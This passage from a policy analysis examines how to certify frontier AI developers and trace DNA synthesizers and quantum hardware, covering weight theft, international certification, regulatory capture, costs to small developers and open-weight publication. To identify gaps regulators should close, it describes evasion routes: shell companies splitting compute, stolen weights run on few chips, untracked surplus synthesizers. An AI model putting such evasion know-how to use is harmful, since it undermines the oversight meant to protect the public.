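Distance makes this harder for the developer, because chips have to exchange updates throughout training and long connections are slow. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The methods have had two years to improve since then, so the authority should not rely on distance for long. It should collect reports from data centres well below the certification threshold and check whether customers have the same owner, since the 27 contracts could be in the names of 27 shell companies.

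Copied weights are very hard to trace. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it on about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far too few to be detected under any of these rules. The November rule also removed an unenforced export control on the weights of the most advanced models. The best chance of detecting a theft is while the file is leaving the developer's computers.

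### Tracing synthesizers and quantum computers

| Item | Who sees the purchase | What US rules require today | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | Maker or reseller | Buyer checks by suppliers on the federal list; export licences for some machines | Private resale |
| DNA reagents | Machine maker or chemical supplier | No routine reports | Ordinary chemicals with many buyers |
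| Quantum cooling equipment | A small number of specialised makers | Export licences for the most powerful systems | Domestic sales, and machines that do not need it |
| Lasers and control electronics | Many suppliers | Export licences for some types | Ordinary laboratory and industrial uses |

American export rules already cover DNA synthesizers that can make strands longer than 1,500 nucleotides in one run with an error rate below 5 percent. Machine Y in the earlier example could therefore need an export licence if it was accurate enough, but its maker could sell it within the United States without telling the government.

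Orders for *reagents*, the chemicals that a synthesizer uses up, can show where a machine is after its first sale. Some machines work only with the maker's own cartridges. If a university stops ordering cartridges and an unknown company starts, the maker can ask whether the machine has changed hands. This method does not work for older machines that accept standard chemicals, and buyers can find those machines through laboratory surplus dealers. Requiring dealers to record buyers would help, although it would miss private sales. Tracking the standard chemicals seems impractical because laboratories use them for so many harmless purposes.

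Quantum computers made from superconducting circuits need refrigerators that reach about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Few companies make these refrigerators, which use helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from nuclear weapons programmes. Makers already need licences to export the most powerful ones, so asking them to report domestic sales too would involve little paperwork. A regulator that watched only refrigerators would miss quantum computers made from trapped atoms or ions, which instead use lasers and vacuum chambers, equipment that thousands of laboratories own.

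### Certifying countries

An American authority cannot inspect a data centre in another country without that country's consent. Trager and colleagues therefore propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license its own developers and data centres under common minimum standards. The organisation would check that each country had adequate laws and enforced them, much as the international aviation body, ICAO, audits national aviation authorities.

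Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to take part. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips. A country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified, so punishing an uncertified country would not require a new political decision each time. Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies for them.

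In one version, governments would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The 10^24 threshold was only an example, and it is now too low to single out frontier models.

Aviation and shipping work similarly. The FAA assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its authority does not. Ports can detain ships from countries that fail to meet maritime standards. But the use of an uncertified model is harder to detect than a substandard ship, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used one to design a car. An import ban would therefore be easier to enforce against online AI services than against everything made with their help.

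Trager and colleagues also recognise that governments might use inspections to steal industrial secrets, and that the agreement could collapse if a major market left. Governments have not set up such an organisation. The proposal allows it to start with a few countries that already regulate frontier AI, which is much more realistic than waiting for the United States and China to agree on its powers.

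### Recognising foreign certificates

*Mutual recognition* means that each country accepts certificates issued by the other. China's aviation law, for example, recognises a foreign aircraft's certificate of airworthiness if it was issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Airlines would struggle to operate if every country they flew to had to certify each aircraft again.

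An AI agreement should let a country suspend its recognition of a foreign certificate while it investigates a serious danger, as countries can in aviation. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

AI laws may not yet be similar enough for countries to recognise each other's certificates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it studied regulate the same subjects in similar terms but disagree about which models to cover. Of the 17 that define the models they regulate, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Developer B, with a model trained using 5 × 10^25 operations, would have duties in the EU but might not need an American certificate, in which case the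 EU would have no certificate to recognise.

Countries could begin by accepting each other's evidence. If a British inspector finds that nobody can copy C's weights without a second person's approval, the American authority could rely on that finding without accepting Britain's whole scheme. This would spare C a second inspection and still let each country set its own threshold.

### China's filing system

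China already checks AI services before they reach the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that can influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Officials can send an application back, so the filing works more like approval than registration.

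A 2024 technical standard illustrates what the assessment covers. Companies check samples of their training data and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, and others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

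The system gives the Chinese government a list of companies and experience in testing their models. But the rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so a company could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and use it only internally without filing. A filing would not prove to another country that the developer guards its weights or has tested the model for help with biological weapons, and that country would be unlikely to accept China's political conditions. An agreement with China would therefore need separate evidence on security and catastrophic risks.

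### Work moving to the laxest country

The most serious objection to certification is that developers will move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. The best evidence comes from chip exports. As the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in those countries.

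This shows that computing can move within a few years, but Chinese companies had an unusually strong reason to go abroad because they could not buy the chips at home. A certificate would be a much smaller burden. If Developer C paid $10 million a year for insurance and $2 million for two assessments, the total would be 0.2 percent of its $6 billion revenue. It would be unlikely to move its staff and data centres to save that amount. A refusal or a long delay could cost it far more, so slow or arbitrary decisions are more likely than fees to drive developers away.

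Shipping has faced a similar problem for longer. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country they have little connection with, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Many owners chose such registries for lower taxes and looser rules. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Similarly, a country could require a certificate from any AI developer that sells to customers there, wherever it trained the model. C would then still have to follow the rules if it moved its data centre abroad, unless it stopped selling in that country.

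Large markets have influenced companies abroad before. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Google and other American companies adopted European privacy rules to keep access to the European market, though changing a privacy policy is cheaper than delaying a model. The United States has also begun to pressure other governments. With the November rule, Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions. This is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed, except that the United States alone sets the terms.

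The threat of losing market access does not deter a developer that wants a model only for its own use, such as one working for a government. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their plan. Other countries can only withhold chips from such a developer and guard their own models from theft. Withholding chips will matter less as more countries learn to make them.

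## Limiting the harm to competition and open research

A certificate would cost Developer C little but could take a tenth of a smaller rival's budget. Critics therefore expect certification to protect the companies that already lead, and their objection is most serious when those companies also help write the rules.

Leading AI companies have tried to shape the regulation of their own industry. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar appeal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Khan notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute,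 Lyons (2026) does not doubt that Altman is sincere about the dangers, but recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utility companies have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. This can happen without bad faith, because a company asked to describe good practice will naturally describe what it already does. A rule might then require a 20-person testing team only because every large developer has one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, see the lobbying for licences as capture already under way. They expect licensed companies to gain influence and to dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand AI.

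Kapoor and Narayanan also think that having fewer developers makes AI less safe. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, one mistaken judgement can lead all of them to reject the same person. A certification scheme that reduced the number of developers would therefore create safety risks to weigh against its benefits.

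### The cost for a small and a large developer

If every certified developer has to pay for two outside assessments a year at $1 million each, and employ ten people on security and compliance at $300,000 a year each, certification costs each developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of AI spending for a developer that spends $50 million a year on AI, but 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion.

| Who pays | Developer spending $50 million | Share of spending | Developer spending $10 billion | Share of spending |
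|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays all its own costs | $5 million | 10% | $5 million | 0.05% |
| Taxpayers fund the assessments | $3 million | 6% | $3 million | 0.03% |
| A levy on AI spending funds the assessments | $3.02 million | 6% | $6.98 million | 0.07% |
| The same levy, and the small developer rents a certified data centre | $1.02 million | 2% | $6.98 million | 0.07% |

Without help, the burden is 200 times heavier for the small developer. A levy of about 0.04 percent of AI spending would pay for both companies' assessments and cost the small developer only $20,000, but most of that developer's costs are for its own staff. It could save more by renting space in a data centre that the regulator had already certified, as *Certified Safe* would allow. The last row shows the burden if renting cut its staff costs to $1 million.

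A delay could cost even more. If the small developer has one product and waits three months for a decision, it spends $12.5 million, a quarter of its yearly budget, before it can start selling. The large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

Many small developers would not need a certificate. A company with $50 million could not afford a training run of 10^26 operations until the price of an hour on one chip fell from $2 to about 70 cents. It could come under the scheme sooner by modifying someone else's large model, if the law counted the original training. It could already afford to exceed ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 operations, and Jayapal's charter requirement has no minimum size.

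For frontier AI developers, computing costs are a much larger barrier than certification costs. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if trends continued. Compliance at $5 million a year would add 0.5 percent to that cost.

Companies that can afford frontier training have more to fear from officials' discretion. In June 2026, after the administration had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to punish companies that are out of political favour.

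Broad principles can also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Schuett and colleagues, who recommend starting with such principles, assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department but less so for a newcomer, which may have to spend money on safeguards before it knows whether the regulator will accept them. A regulator that keeps its principles broad should therefore publish examples of safeguards it has accepted and answer small companies' questions before they apply.

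### Evidence from drugs, airlines and banks

Drug approval provides the best measurements of how a regulator treats newcomers. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) modelled early entrant protection, in which the first companies in a market get easier treatment than later ones, and tested it on FDA reviews. Drugs that came later in the order of approval for their category tended to have longer reviews. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in that order was associated with a review about 3.6 months longer.

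Regulatory capture could explain why regulators review newcomers' drugs more slowly, but so could pressure from patients. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to approve the first drug, and the pressure eases once they have it. The model predicts that later companies will be at a disadvantage even if their drugs are better. A regulator trying only to please patients can therefore end up protecting established companies, so slower reviews for newcomers do not by themselves prove capture.

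Large companies may also have an advantage in testing. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run tests that the regulator sees. When the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, which can test more cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When the testing period is long, the pattern reverses. AI tests take much less time than clinical trials, which suggests the first pattern would apply to AI, but the model is theoretical and nobody has measured the effect for AI.

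Medical devices show a different pattern from drugs. The first device of a new type spent about 34 percent longer in review than later ones, or roughly seven months, and small companies were less likely to be first. Reviews became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. This is encouraging for certification, because the authority can publish its criteria without lowering its standards.

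Mulligan (2022) found that more companies entered the market and prices fell after a 2017 law reduced barriers to making generic drugs. He estimated that the benefits of competition outweighed the loss of innovation from easier copying. In disease categories where FDA reviews had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. Slow reviews may have deterred them, although the difficulty of treating some diseases could explain both the slower reviews and the smaller number of drugs.

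These results apply only partly to AI. A generic drug copies one whose effects doctors already know, while a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody has seen. A generic is more like a small developer's model that can do no more than models already on sale. The authority could offer that developer a shorter review, as drug regulators do for generics. But delay probably matters more in AI than in medicine. If leading developers release a model every two months, a newcomer that waits 3.6 months longer than its rivals falls one or two releases behind.

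American airlines show what happens when a regulator controls entry for economic reasons. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board to start scheduled domestic services, and the board approved none. It had to consider whether the public needed another airline, which gave existing airlines an argument against every applicant. Congress opened the market in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety certificates, and many new airlines started flying. An AI law should therefore forbid the authority from considering whether the market needs another developer, and give competitors no right to object to an application.

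Regulation can get too much of the blame when fewer companies enter an industry. More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in an average year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in the five years from 2009 to 2013. Many bankers blamed the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall even without the new rules. Similarly, if few new AI companies appear after Congress passes a certification law, the price of chips could be as much to blame as the law.

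Licensing can also work as intended. Care improved when American states began to license health workers such as midwives, though there is some evidence that such gains shrink as requirements get stricter. This favours a certificate with a few demanding conditions over one with a long list.

### Voluntary testing and lawsuits as alternatives

Lyons would avoid the barrier by relying on companies' self-interest and on lawsuits. He points out that no law made Anthropic hold back Mythos. The company's own tests revealed the danger, and it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defences. Courts would punish less careful companies, and industry standards would develop from those cases.

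The history of drugs shows the danger of relying on lawsuits. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that it killed more than 100 people before officials recovered the last 234 gallons. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Lawsuits could not have undone the deaths, and a published AI model would be harder to recover than bottles of medicine.

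*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggests voluntary testing by existing federal agencies. A new company that couldn't spare the staff could decline, but a careless company could also decline.

*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting and says that the government can already, in effect, veto a model's release. If that is right, newcomers would remain dependent on officials' goodwill if certification were rejected, with no published criteria or right of appeal. The administration has since moved towards voluntary commitments, which weakens this argument somewhat, but the administration could still apply export controls to the next model it dislikes.

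### Open-weight models

Certification works poorly for open-weight models. The authority can set conditions for the company that first publishes the weights, but thousands of people may then copy and modify them, and most will never deal with the authority.

The argument for restricting publication is that nobody can recall a published model or cut off the people who misuse it. If one user in a million wants to cause a disaster, a model with ten million users has ten such users.

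Openness lets outsiders study and improve a model without its developer's permission. They can examine the numbers inside it (its weights), repeat the company's safety tests and try new ways to control it. Beren (2024), in the personal blog post *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety and wants regulation to favour newcomers. Others would dispute "most", but a lot of safety research depends on access to weights. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could impede such research and leave a handful of rich companies in control of the market.

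Open models also help defenders. A hospital could use one to search its own network for weaknesses without sending sensitive data to another company. Kapoor and Narayanan add that decades of experience in computer security support dealing with flaws openly rather than hiding them. That experience applies less well to a model's dangerous abilities, because most users will install a repair for a flaw in ordinary software, but a person who wants to misuse a model will not install one that makes it refuse harmful requests.

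In a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin distinguishes regulating how people use AI from regulating its development. He thinks regulating development is much harder, because the knowledge is public, computing power is for sale and no country can control what others build. But laws on use mostly deter people who can be caught, which may not include someone running a downloaded model at home.

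How much a restriction achieves depends on how soon someone else will publish. Suppose an American company wants to release a model that can attack power grids, and a foreign company outside the scheme will release an equally capable one two months later. Refusing permission delays attackers by two months, or by two years if the foreign model is two years away. Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to gain a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, could be trained for less than $1 million.

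Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gives the authority some warning. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model in January, they can expect it in an open one around May and help software makers repair the flaws it exploits in the meantime. The estimate is for general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology. Four months is also too short to repair much of the equipment in hospitals and power stations.

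A sensible scheme would put nearly all its effort into the decision to publish:

- If a model is no more capable than those people can already download, the developer notifies the authority and publishes it.
- If it is more capable, the developer first offers it as a hosted service and gives the weights to vetted researchers, who have perhaps 60 days to try to remove its safeguards.
- If they succeed and the model has a dangerous ability, the authority can ask a judge to block publication.
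- People who download a published model need no certificate to run it or make ordinary changes.

During the 60-day stage, one of the researchers could leak the weights, so the researchers should work on the developer's computers or in a certified data centre. Under the first rule, developers could reach a dangerous level without any review if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last. The authority should therefore check each model against a fixed list of dangerous abilities as well as comparing it with its predecessors.

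### Universities and small laboratories

Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, but many use DNA synthesizers and some build experimental machines. Suppose a research group with a $1 million yearly grant is developing a new way to make DNA. If a maker's certificate cost $200,000 a year, the group would spend a fifth of its grant on it, even if it never sold a machine.

The law could let the group register instead, if it keeps the prototype in its own laboratory and screens every sequence above the length threshold. Screening need not be expensive, since free software such as SecureDNA exists. The group would need a certificate once it sold or lent the machine, and approval as a provider if it made DNA for other organisations.

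A university with a 40-qubit quantum computer would at most have to register the machine. The export rules do not require a separate licence for each foreign researcher who works on it, and the law should not either.

Researchers also need to run small code-breaking calculations, because these show how close quantum computers are to breaking the codes people actually use. Instead of refusing every such job, which would stop this research, an operator could accept attacks on keys that the researcher made for the purpose. Researchers could prove that a key is theirs by using its secret half to sign a message chosen by the operator, which someone attacking another person's key could not do.

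Research exemptions are much riskier when they apply to AI companies, because almost everything these companies do before release could count as research. Both of OpenAI's breaches in 2026 involved systems the company was using internally, and a loosely written exemption might have covered that use. The exemption should depend on what the system can do and what it is connected to. For example, a university could study a dangerous model on computers with no outside connection under a simple permit, while a company that gave the same model internet access would need a certificate.

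### Testing the remedies

Most remedies for the burden on newcomers have some cost to safety, but a few have almost none.

| Remedy | Does it weaken safety? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for small developers | Yes, if size is the only test | A small company distils or modifies a dangerous model |
| Fees in proportion to AI spending | Very little | The regulator depends on its largest payer |
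| Publicly funded assessment | Only if money runs short | Assessors do fewer tests |
| Research exemption | Yes, if the law does not define research | Companies describe internal use as research |
| Expiry date for the law | Yes, if all duties end together | Congress fails to renew it in time |
| Limits on industry seats | Slightly | The board lacks people who understand the tests |

A company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI was little known to the public before it released ChatGPT, which transformed the industry, so such a law might not have covered the company at the time of the release. Small developers could have simpler forms and longer deadlines, but any developer with a demonstrably dangerous model should have to protect its weights.

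Charging fees in proportion to spending is the safest remedy. But in the example above, the large developer would pay 99.5 percent of the levy, and officials might hesitate to suspend a company that funded almost all their assessments. Congress should set the agency's budget separately and keep a reserve that could replace the largest payer's contribution for a year.

A hostile government can cut public funding for assessments, and the funding also goes to companies that don't need it. The government could instead pay for small developers' assessments and charge large developers the full cost. The tests should be equally demanding for both, or a small company's certificate will be worth less to its customers.

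An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the scheme if the dangers turned out to be smaller than people feared. But Congress also lets useful laws lapse. In July 2023 it failed to renew the programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce its security standards. An AI company could delay expensive safeguards in the hope that the certification law would expire too.

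A better design would let only some duties lapse. If Congress did not renew the requirement to get permission after five years, it could become a requirement to register, while developers would still have to guard model weights and report incidents. Newcomers would no longer face the largest barrier, and the government would still know who was building frontier models. An independent review in the fourth year could give Congress evidence on how many companies had applied, how long they had waited and why any had given up.

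Limiting industry seats is the most direct way to address capture. Developers with three of the 12 seats on a standards board cannot pass a rule alone. But together they can block any rule that needs ten votes, so the board should decide by simple majority. At least one of the three seats should go to a small or open-weight developer, whose interests often differ from those of the largest companies.

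The board would still need the large companies' technical knowledge. They could give evidence in public, and the board could publish the wording they proposed and its reasons for accepting it. A small competitor could then object that a draft rule describes one company's way of working, and propose another test that protects the public equally well.
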